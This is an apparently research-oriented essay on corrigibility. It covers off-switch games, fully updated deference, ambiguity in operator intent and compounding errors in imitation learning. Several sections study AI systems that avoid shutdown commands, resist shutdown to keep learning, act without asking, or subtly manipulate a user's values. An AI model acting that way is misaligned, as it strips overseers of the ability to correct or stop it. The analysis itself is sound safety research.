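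Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders it has seen most probable, should nearly always choose to obey the first order it receives, unless no possible weights could justify that order. They therefore had the robot obey its first ten orders regardless of its estimate, and record how often it would have obeyed if each order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features was probably incomplete, so it kept obeying. The robot did better with this test when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't. The test is promising because the robot can detect that features are missing without knowing which ones, by checking how often its operator gives orders it can't explain.

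But the robot might not notice. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagined a human who chooses repeatedly between a good action and a bad one, and a robot that mistakes the two for a single action. Whenever the robot tries to perform that action, it performs the bad one. During the trial period it predicts the human's choice perfectly, since it sees only one option. It passes the trial and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down while believing it understands them. The backup agent made the same mistake when it treated "old files" and "old system" as one thing.

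Carey also worked through a simpler error in the formula an AI uses to score outcomes. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action either gains 2 or loses 50. The AI doesn't know θ but can learn about it from the human's orders. Its formula is right in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

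The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ and assigns it the right probabilities. But the risky action looks better to it than the safe one under both values, so nothing the human could tell it about θ would change its choice. The value of information is zero, and the AI ignores her. In the 5% of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, it loses 50. These losses bring the average value of the whole game down to about −1, however well she gives her orders.

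A shutdown command doesn't help by itself, because the faulty AI still expects to gain by continuing. If programmers force the AI to obey the command, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which raises the game's value to 0.9. But if the AI can choose a route on which it never receives the command, the faulty AI takes that route, and the losses return.

Carey then tried rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown. With a large reward, the AI preferred being shut down to doing its job, even when its formula was right. With a reward equal to what it expected from carrying on, it accepted shutdown if avoiding the command had a small disadvantage, and avoided the command if doing so had a small benefit. He concluded that designers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and keeps working when the rest of the system is wrong.

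These numbers are invented, so they show that a single error can remove the reason to defer, not how often this will happen. Gleave remarked that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that to his knowledge the original game's designers had never claimed otherwise. That is fair, but an off switch is mainly useful when someone has made a mistake. Carey returned to the question with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023), which proves that, under four conditions, an assistance-game agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would request it. Two of the conditions are that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed. An agent that has misunderstood its operator could easily fail to meet that last condition without knowing it.

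### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

An agent can also have good reason not to ask, even if it understands its operator perfectly. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the best joint strategy sometimes requires the AI to act without asking.

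In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for the job, which works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

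| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, being asked gives her no information about the code. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. Legacy code can at worst fail harmlessly, and she can now infer from being asked that the code is modern.

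Giving the human more information can make the best assistant ask less. Garber and colleagues constructed a variant with three versions of the operating system. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. If she sees the full number, the best assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Because she knows more, she and the assistant can divide the work in a way that yields a higher payoff with fewer questions.

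Messages can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring to her is among the best strategies. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more possible message can change the best strategy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

So a low rate of asking doesn't prove that an agent has misread human intent. But the case for acting without asking depends on both players knowing the payoffs exactly, as they do in this model. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 actually destroys records, causing a loss of 100 where the assistant expects a loss of 1. Running legacy code without asking would then have an average payoff of −23, but the policy would look just as efficient until the records were destroyed.

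The presence of other agents can give an agent even less reason to ask. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that each defer to people on their own will still defer when they interact. The version on Agrawal's website, *Multi-Agent Off-Switch*, uses the example of two nations that each have an AI system. If each system thinks the other might act without consulting anyone, waiting for human approval could give the other side an advantage, so both may act hastily even though each would have waited on its own.

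### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers because it has something to learn may stop deferring once it has learnt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the *Problem of fully updated deference*.

He imagines an AI that believes one of three utility functions, or ways of scoring outcomes, is the true one and that people know which. It starts to pursue the first, and its programmers reach for the shutdown button. The AI takes this as evidence that the first function is wrong. If whatever scores well on one of the remaining two functions scores badly on the other, the AI can't do well by guessing or by compromising. It expects a better result if it lets people shut it down and pursue the right function themselves, so it defers.

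But the AI could also avoid shutdown, keep watching people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function more effectively than they could. By its own estimate, this is better than being switched off, so an AI that expects to learn the right function later has a reason to resist shutdown now.

This would matter less if the AI were certain to end up with the right answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander illustrates the danger by imagining an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour, so it asks. People tell it red, and it makes red paperclips. As with the backups, the agent asks about what it doubts, and the answer doesn't correct its other mistake, in this case wanting to fill the universe with paperclips at all.

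Yudkowsky considered several solutions. One was to make the AI believe that it can't discover the true function by watching people. This fails because the AI defers only because it expects people to act on the true function, and if they do, their behaviour reveals it. Another was to give the AI a doubt that no observation could resolve. The AI would then pursue the average of the remaining possibilities, much as if it had a fixed goal. A solution seems to require an AI that expects its own reasoning to go wrong even after it has allowed for that expectation, and Yudkowsky left how to build one as an open problem.

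Russell replied in Alexander's post that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. An AI that started with a broad range of possible goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. People might object even to the observing, so the AI would ask about that too unless it was guaranteed to be harmless. Russell thought that if the range left out people's true goal but included one that differed by 0.1%, the result would probably still be far better than people could manage unaided.

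Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more information is not worth the effort of getting it, which happens well before it is certain. At that point, its beliefs about what people want may still be very wrong. Alexander declined to judge between them, but he said they disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

The backup agent supports Yudkowsky on one point, because it stops asking at p = 0.0005 even though no probability in its calculation has to be zero. Russell is right that a broad range of starting possibilities removes the worst cases, but it is unclear whether anyone can supply one. Carey thought it intractable to reason about all possible worlds and values, so designers will have to rely on approximations, which will leave some possibilities out. In Gleave's example of how an omission might look to a human,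 an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream won't change its mind when you beg for chocolate. It may instead decide that you have a bias against admitting how plain your tastes are.

### Knowing what counts as high-impact

So far the backup agent has had the stakes right and the probability wrong. The reverse error also stops it from asking. If the agent has the correct p of 0.05 but thinks backups are only spare copies, it might value the wrong deletion at −2 instead of −1,000. It then estimates that deleting everything is worth 9.4, which is still more than asking.

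zhukeepa's high-impact calibration, the requirement that an AI recognise nearly every action its operator would consider high-impact, is meant to exclude this error. zhukeepa gave six premises for thinking that safe deference depends on it and that it will be hard to achieve:

1. An AI without this calibration can make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Corrigibility depends critically on it, because the AI has to know when to check with the person it serves.
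3. To acquire it, the AI has to generalise correctly from examples of high-impact and low-impact actions to situations unlike those examples.
4. To generalise that reliably, it needs the concepts that the person uses.
5. It can't learn those concepts unless it knows how to pursue the person's values in the way that she pursues them.
6. An AI whose mind starts out very different from hers can't model her concepts unless it is much more intelligent than she is.

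zhukeepa concludes that an AI meant to help with everything won't know when to ask if it isn't much more intelligent than its operator, and that with enough autonomy it will do great harm. An AI that is much more intelligent might know when to ask, but zhukeepa wouldn't trust it.

Christiano rejected the second, fourth and fifth premises and the conclusion, though he allowed that the disagreement might come down to definitions. He objected to the second premise's use of "incorrigible", because he would call such an AI mistaken but not incorrigible. He rejected the fourth because sharing a person's concepts is, in his view, only one way to generalise reliably. He didn't understand what the fifth meant or why it might be true.

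His objection to the fourth premise seems right. A temporary office worker can learn within a day to ask before spending money, deleting records or writing to a customer, without seeing the business as its owner does. An agent could also ask whenever a situation looked unfamiliar, without needing a view about what the operator values. Such rules won't catch everything, since halving the checkout servers spends no money and deletes nothing, but they would catch many of the damaging cases.

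The sixth premise has also become less plausible, because language models learnt a great deal about human concepts from human writing without first becoming much more intelligent than people. Wei Dai raised a similar worry in the same discussion, that an AI whose mind started out very different from a human's might model its user badly and so be more dangerous than a human assistant. Christiano replied that a human-level AI wouldn't necessarily model people worse than people do, and that how well it did so would depend mostly on the model's capacity and what its training required.

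His objection to the second premise has less practical force, because it concerns only what to call the failure. The operator has lost her backups whether the agent was incorrigible or merely mistaken. But the distinction affects what she should do next, because a merely mistaken agent will accept her correction. She can tell it how bad losing a backup is, and with that value at −1,000 and p = 0.05, it will ask next time.

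## Which intent is meant, and the regress of checking

When an operator corrects an agent, she tells it what she wants at that moment. She may have wanted something different last week, and she might change her mind again after an hour's thought. These wishes usually agree for old backups but can differ greatly for a larger order, so an agent that checks its plan against "what she means" has to choose which wish to use.

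In the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the participant who doubted that roughly knowing what people mean would be enough gave an example. An operator has just switched on an AGI for the first time, and in her excitement she tells it to distribute a cure for ageing. She may be picturing helicopters spraying the cure. The participant listed several things the AGI could take her to mean, ranging roughly from that picture to a full theory of her values. The AGI would have to check something different for each one.

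| What the AGI follows | What it does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| The picture in her head | Sprays the cure from helicopters | Whether the helicopters can reach everyone |
| What she would want after long thought | Picks a better method, such as aeroplanes | Whether the plan fits its prediction of her considered choice |
| Her wishes, plus problems she might notice later | Warns her that some governments may react rashly, and lets her call it off | Whether she still wants to go ahead |
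| Her wishes, plus problems she might never notice | Teaches her the ideas she needs to understand them | Whether she has understood, and still wants to go ahead |
| Her judgement, once she reasons better | Teaches her better ways to examine her own values | Whether she then thinks the plan serves them |
| Her values, fully extrapolated | Takes the order to mean "maximise human flourishing" and does that | Whether the plan produces flourishing, by its own theory |

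The participant added a possibility that doesn't fit on this scale. The AGI could remind her that she had meant to be careful with it, and ask whether she really wants to begin with something so drastic. This is probably the most useful check, and the AGI would only need to remember what she had decided earlier, without any theory of her values.

An AGI following the picture in her head would have only practical questions for her. One following her considered wishes or her extrapolated values might not ask her anything, because it can compare the plan with its own prediction of what she would say, even though that prediction comes from the same idea of her that it is checking.

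There is also no obvious place to stop between one row and the next. The participant argued that working out what a sentence means gradually becomes working out what the speaker ultimately values. People sense when further inference becomes excessive, but that sense depends on complicated human ideas of what is normal, which an AGI might not share.

### Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values

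In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) separates six things that an AI could follow. The narrowest is a person's instructions, and Gabriel uses King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, to warn against following them literally. An AGI told to "distribute a cure for ageing" could comply by handing out a dozen doses, because the instruction doesn't specify who should receive the cure.

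The next kind of intent is expressed intention, or what she meant by the words. Herd's do-what-I-mean-and-check agent aims at this. Gabriel thinks that grasping it may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture, institutions and practices that let people understand what others leave unsaid. Even then, it is unclear whether she intended the helicopters or merely imagined them.

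An AI could follow a person's revealed preferences, the ones her behaviour shows. But many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour is informative only about choices that people actually face, so it can't show how she would distribute a cure for ageing. The AI could instead follow her informed preferences, which are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. But Gabriel points out that a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt people.

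The last two are her interests, meaning what is objectively good for her, and values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. An AGI that sets out to maximise human flourishing is acting mostly on these rather than on her order. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. An AI could then ask her which of her past choices expressed her values, though few of those choices will resemble the current one.

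Gabriel favours letting people direct an AI within limits set by moral principles, because intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful. The ageing cure shows why he might want such limits. The people under the helicopters haven't agreed to take a drug, and none of the readings in the table gives their refusal independent weight. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether an assistant should consider only its user or other people as well. If an agent checks its actions only against the operator's intent, those checks protect bystanders only as far as the agent thinks she would want them to.

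### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn up a similar scale for AI systems themselves, the *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, in an entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. The scale ranks AIs by how much they understand about their users. Most of the entry's examples involve an AI whose users want it to cure a patient's cancer.

1. No understanding of human intentions. The AI may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, so its users have to vet every effect themselves.
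2. "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike". The AI knows that people generally care about health, so its plan already includes sealing the cut blood vessels. Its users need fewer rounds of questions.
3. "Do What You Know I Understood". The AI also has a model of what its users believe. It reports where they expect one result and it expects another.
4. "Do What I Know I Mean". The AI can predict how its users behave, and learns about their preferences from that. After reading a large amount of online writing, it can guess that they want the cancer cured because they want the patient to be healthier.
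5. "Do What I Don't Know I Mean". The AI notices when some further piece of knowledge might change a user's mind.
6. Extrapolated volition. The AI does what it thinks the user, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as it is.

When an AI only predicts that its user would change her mind, Arbital recommends that it warn her rather than act on the prediction, unless people have great trust in its model of her. Suppose the AGI predicts that its operator would call off the flights if she knew that a nearby government might mistake them for an attack. It should tell her about this risk and let her decide. If the prediction is wrong, the warning takes a minute of her time, whereas acting on the prediction would mistakenly override her order. Warnings don't help with the opposite error, in which the AGI wrongly expects her not to care, because it then has no reason to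 warn her.

"Do What You Know I Understood" is the most promising level for an agent with a wrong intent model. The shop's manager expected product searches to stay fast after the catalogue moved, while the agent expected them to take four seconds. If the agent had reported that difference, she would have seen the problem, even though the agent had no idea that she cared about search speed. The check compares two predictions about events, so it depends much less on the agent's model of what she wants. It still depends on that model a little, because any large plan will produce thousands of small surprises, and the agent needs some sense of what matters to her to decide which ones to report.

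Higher levels aren't always safer. A detailed model of human preferences is harder to train and more likely to break if it produces plans that nobody fully supervises. According to Arbital, the danger may be smaller if the model only flags problems in plans that came from elsewhere. A good model of human psychology also makes it easier for an AI to deceive its programmers if something else goes wrong. Users may also stop checking carefully once the AI is nearly always right.

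Even asking the user can be dangerous at the top of the scale. In Arbital's example, the AI tells its user that if she were superhuman enough, she would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, and asks whether she would like to check.

### The regress

One might hope to avoid choosing a level by telling the AGI to use whichever one the operator means. The participant in the shutdown discussion thought this would solve nothing, because the problem is recursive. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

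1. "Distribute a cure for ageing" has several readings, and the agent must adopt one before it can act.
2. To guard against the wrong one, the operator adds, "Check that it's what I mean."
3. That instruction has several readings too. "What I mean" could refer to any row of the table, and "check" could mean asking her, predicting her answer or going over the plan alone.
4. The agent chooses among these readings with its intent model.
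5. If she adds, "Interpret 'check what I mean' the way I mean it," the agent interprets this with the same intent model and arrives at the same place.
6. The same happens with any further instruction to interpret her correctly.

Therefore, no instruction of this kind can repair a wrong intent model. The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, and Bayes' rule shows why that step holds. Suppose the agent gives a 70% chance that the user wants it to follow her considered wishes and a 30% chance that she wants the picture in her head. She would be equally likely to say "interpret it the way I mean it" in either case, so hearing it doesn't change the agent's probabilities.

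The argument doesn't show that the agent will misread her. If its model of her intent is right, it will interpret all three instructions correctly, and the last one will be redundant. But another instruction to interpret her properly can't make the model right, so something else has to.

### Plus and quus

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar regress, which Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises him, people can interpret any interpretation in more than one way, so interpretation can't be what ultimately makes our way of applying a rule correct. If it were, any action would agree with the rule on some reading.

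In 1982 Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls his commentary the most widely discussed on the subject. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. On that reading the answer should be 5. Every sum you have done fits both rules, so your past use of the word doesn't show that 125 is right. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models.

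The shop's agent could have been in this position before Friday evening. If every change until then had been both permanent and noticeable to customers, or neither, the manager's past answers would fit both readings of "irreversible".

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that no rule given to a machine can contain the criteria for its own application, and that any rule added to explain it will also need interpreting. They think people are more exposed to this problem the more causal power a machine has. A chess program can't do much harm however it interprets the rules of chess, but the same ingenuity in interpreting rules is dangerous in a machine that can act outside the game.

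According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means. If that were true, there would be no intent for the agent's model to diverge from. The regress of checking requires only that the operator means something and that the agent may be wrong about it. An operator who sees helicopters spraying the neighbours can tell that something has gone wrong without a theory of meaning.

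### Stopping the regress

According to Wittgenstein, people can follow rules without working through an endless series of interpretations because they share a practice. Adults correct a child who is learning to add until she adds as they do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine whose answers match the patterns of arithmetic isn't thereby following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues note, more specifically, that other speakers continue to hold a person to a rule, while a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgements about fixed cases.

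An agent at work is somewhere between the two. The shop's manager will correct the agent on Saturday, and if the agent runs on a language model, it has learned from an enormous record of people using and correcting words. But such learning may not extend to new cases. When Barman and colleagues tested models on addition, the models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Published remedies extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none prevented the collapse. This is only weak evidence about intent, since reading a manager's email is very different from adding long numbers.

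Practice may also not have settled the matter yet. Badea and Artus describe the "flying wedge", a tactic in early American football in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it. It was dangerous and dull to watch, and people may not have realised how much they valued the skill and flair it drove out until teams began using it. The sport then banned it.

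There is no custom yet for distributing a cure for ageing, but there are customs for giving out medicines, such as testing them first and asking the patient. An agent that had absorbed those customs would reject the helicopters without needing a theory of what "mean" means. Shared practice can therefore stop the regress, most reliably when the order resembles something people have done before.

Developers might try to give an agent such habits by training it to check properly instead of telling it to. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds ambiguity here too, both when people write the rules for training a model and when someone applies them to cases. This ambiguity passes directly into the training signal. Training ends the regress, but it may leave the agent with the wrong reading of the rules.

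A simpler reply is that the agent can ask about the specific case. It might ask, "Shall I spray this from helicopters over people who haven't agreed to take it?" The operator can say no without defining anything. The fifth step of the argument doesn't apply here, because her answer depends on what she wants and so gives the agent new information. Herd relies on this reply. He holds that the operator decides what her intent is, that the agent only has to understand what she meant by her words, and that the two can clear up any doubt in conversation.

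This seems to be the best of the replies, but it settles only the cases that come up. Her "no" doesn't settle the question about the aeroplanes, and the agent still uses its intent model to decide what to ask and how far to extend her answer. The reply replaces a single question that no one can answer with many that she can. For most work that is a very good exchange, because the operator only needs the current plan to be right and doesn't need a guarantee about every possible plan.

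Finally, an agent might need to find the right reading only often enough. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that small flaws are a serious problem in an AI that pursues long-term goals extremely hard, but that safe instruction-following tolerates much more error. For most orders, the possible readings also lead to the same action. They lead to different actions when an order is large, unprecedented or hasty, so errors will tend to occur where they do the most damage. How often the agent must be right depends on this pattern and on how errors accumulate.

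### The valet and the photograph albums

Asking a concrete question works less well if the way the agent asks it changes the answer. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagines an ageing billionaire who wants to look through the family photograph albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see every album, so his valet can change the will by putting the best pictures of one grandnephew on top. An honest valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to judge by and choose pictures accordingly.

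But the billionaire may say that he cares only about kindness when the valet knows that he also values flattery and could gently coax him into admitting it. He may be growing senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. It is then unclear whether the valet should serve the man he is, the man he was or the man he thinks he was. And if he decides to leave the money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good, whatever the valet teaches him will shape what he wants.

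Armstrong concludes that an AI can't keep a person in control just by avoiding threats, lies and other bad methods. If the AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, no list of forbidden methods would be complete. One would have to judge the AI by comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some ideal version of that outcome. The AI must work out the person's true values to aim for that ideal, but it could then simply pursue those values, and corrigibility would add little. Armstrong confines this claim to strong corrigibility, especially in powerful AIs whose decisions have long-term effects. He allows that an AI might only need to find a range of acceptable outcomes, and thinks weaker versions of corrigibility are useful as training wheels.

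Paul Christiano replied that one can ask what the AI is trying to achieve, without judging it by its manners or the final outcome. If someone asked him whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. If the AI admitted it was trying to make him believe something, he would tell it it had misunderstood him, and it would change its behaviour. If it lied, he could ask related questions until he noticed an inconsistency. To pass enough of these tests, a manipulative AI would need an elaborate set of consistent lies, which he thought would be clearly distinct from corrigible behaviour.

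Such tests are better at catching a liar than an agent that is sincerely mistaken. Another commenter imagined an AI that openly offers to discuss the arguments for and against some value. It is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and presents them very clearly. The user could ask it many questions, get only truthful answers and still be convinced of something wrong. Armstrong added that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible. Christiano accepted that moral errors would remain. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and he expected it to be cautious about irreversible commitments.

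Armstrong's argument does little to undermine a check on the shop's servers, because the manager has a settled wish about the checkout page that no honest way of asking is likely to change. The AGI's operator, however, has no settled view about how to end ageing, so her answer could depend on whether the AGI first mentions the people who will die of old age while she hesitates or the governments that may panic.

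The commenter also asked whether an AI should answer to the user as she was at the start or as she is now. Christiano chose the current user, because otherwise her corrections couldn't keep drawing the AI back towards what she wants. By that rule, the AGI should follow what the operator wants now that she is excited, even though she had earlier resolved to be careful. But it can still remind her of that resolution before she decides.

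## How small errors add up over many steps

An order such as "distribute a cure for ageing" takes thousands of actions, and an agent could misread its operator at any of them. The participant in the shutdown discussion who listed the readings of that order thought this made a roughly right idea of human intent too dangerous to rely on. A more knowledgeable AI may find that something people don't yet understand, in fundamental physics or philosophy for example, affects the order in a way the operator never considered. A rough idea of what she meant could then fail badly. The participant concluded that each command would risk killing everyone, with the danger "scaling exponentially with the command's complexity".

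The comment gives no numbers or derivation. The usual calculation behind such a claim has four premises:

1. The agent has the same chance of making an error at every step.
2. An error at one step makes an error at another step neither more nor less likely.
3. Nobody repairs an error once the agent has made it.
4. One error is enough to ruin the task.

If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the agent gets all n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is 1%. A good independent check might catch 90% of the errors, while a check that uses the same intent model as the agent, and so shares its mistakes, might catch only 20%.

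| Check | Errors left per step | 10 steps all succeed | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 0.8% | 92% | 45% | 0.03% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The two checks look almost equally good on a ten-step job, but on a hundred-step job the agent is fairly reliable with the independent check and fails more often than not with the other.

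The chance of success falls exponentially as the number of steps increases. The chance of failure rises from 1% for one step to about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred, and doubling the number of steps never more than doubles it. The danger would grow exponentially with complexity only if the number of steps did too, which is possible but needs a separate argument.

The fourth premise is also much too strong for most work. If only one error in a hundred is disastrous and people can fix the rest, an unchecked agent's risk of disaster over 100 steps is about 1%. The participant may have had good reasons to expect a superintelligent agent's errors to be worse than that, but those reasons aren't part of the formula.

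Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. They borrow its simplifying assumptions from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who used similar ones on a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is about ln(s)/ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it increases the number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing from 69 to 693.

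### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Premise two, that errors are independent, is known to fail in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of a car at the edge. If the program drifts to the edge, it is in a situation it rarely saw in training, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

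*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much errors can add up when a program learns to imitate an expert. Let ε be the program's error rate in the situations the expert encounters, and T the number of steps. If errors didn't affect one another, the program would make Tε mistakes on average. But if each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the program's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

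The bound is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it. In a 100-step task with an average error rate of 0.1% on the expert's route, all of that error could fall on the first step, where the program would go wrong 10% of the time. If a wrong first step leads somewhere the program always errs, it makes 100 mistakes in one run out of ten, an average of 10 per run. Independent errors would average 0.1. If the program instead has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, the average is about 5 mistakes for 100 steps and 19 for 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

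Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a program to copy the recordings.
2. Let the program do the task, and note the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
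4. Add those answers to the recordings, train a new program on the whole set, and repeat.

The driver would have to say how to steer back from the edge of the road. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

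But if nobody can undo the wrong action, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one. The shop's manager can switch her checkout servers back on in ten minutes, but expert advice can't restore payroll records that had no other copy.

DAgger also depends on the expert's answers being right. An operator could serve as the expert by looking at an agent's work partway through and telling it what she would have done. If the agent instead supplied those answers from its own idea of her intent, it would train itself to repeat its misreadings.

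Recent work applies the same idea to agents built on language models. Such an agent's input includes everything it has written so far, so its own earlier reasoning can also lead it into situations it didn't see in training. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), an expert model takes over from a student model at a random point and finishes the task, though this loses DAgger's full guarantee. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns by the student and the teacher and trains the student on the teacher's answers. A student with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 27.3% on software tasks, ahead of published agents twice its size. In both papers the expert is another model, so the student learns that model's interpretation of the task, including any mistakes in it.

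### When copying is enough, and when it is worse

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and plain copying can do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved this under three conditions:

- The program trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Language models usually train this way.
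- It uses the same parameters at every step, as language models also do.
- The expert's way of acting is among those the program is able to represent.

If the total payoff has a fixed maximum, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the length of the task. Suppose the program has a thousand candidate policies, one of them the expert's. By the paper's formula, ten thousand demonstrations are enough to keep the program's payoff from falling short of the expert's by more than 1% of the maximum, with 95% confidence, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If the payoff builds up step by step, the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

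The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the program's run and the expert's are identical until the program first departs from it. Errors the program then makes in unfamiliar situations can't raise the chance of its ever departing. Longer demonstrations also contain more evidence about which policy is right. Foster and colleagues conclude that DAgger brings no general improvement under these conditions, though it can still help where they don't hold. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the program perform worse.

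The third condition is the one an agent with a wrong intent model is likely to break. The backup agent could represent "everything" and "more than a year old" but not "from the old accounting system", so no number of demonstrations would have led it to the right policy. Foster and colleagues left a thorough study of such cases outside the scope of their paper. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies them for models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, comparing the trained model with the best model the program could represent. With any training method based on predicting the next token, the factor by which the trained model can fall short grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Other methods could avoid this in principle, but they face tradeoffs between data and computation.

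For machines with continuous controls, such as a robot arm, the theoretical results are worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out without any control input. They construct two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert whose corrections stabilise it but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but wouldn't copy the expert, and a learner that copies well enough destabilises one of them.

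Simchowitz and colleagues found two ways to avoid this exponential growth in errors. A robot can commit to several actions at a time, or it can learn from demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can keep errors from growing exponentially.

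This result is the theory's closest match to the participant's word "exponentially", but it doesn't directly apply to an agent that chooses among words and commands. Those actions are discrete, so errors compound at most polynomially in the number of steps, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound, which grows with the square of that number.

### Error rates over long tasks

The first premise, a constant error rate, can be tested against data on real agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has given many models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.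 Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at least 99% of the time only on tasks of under a minute.

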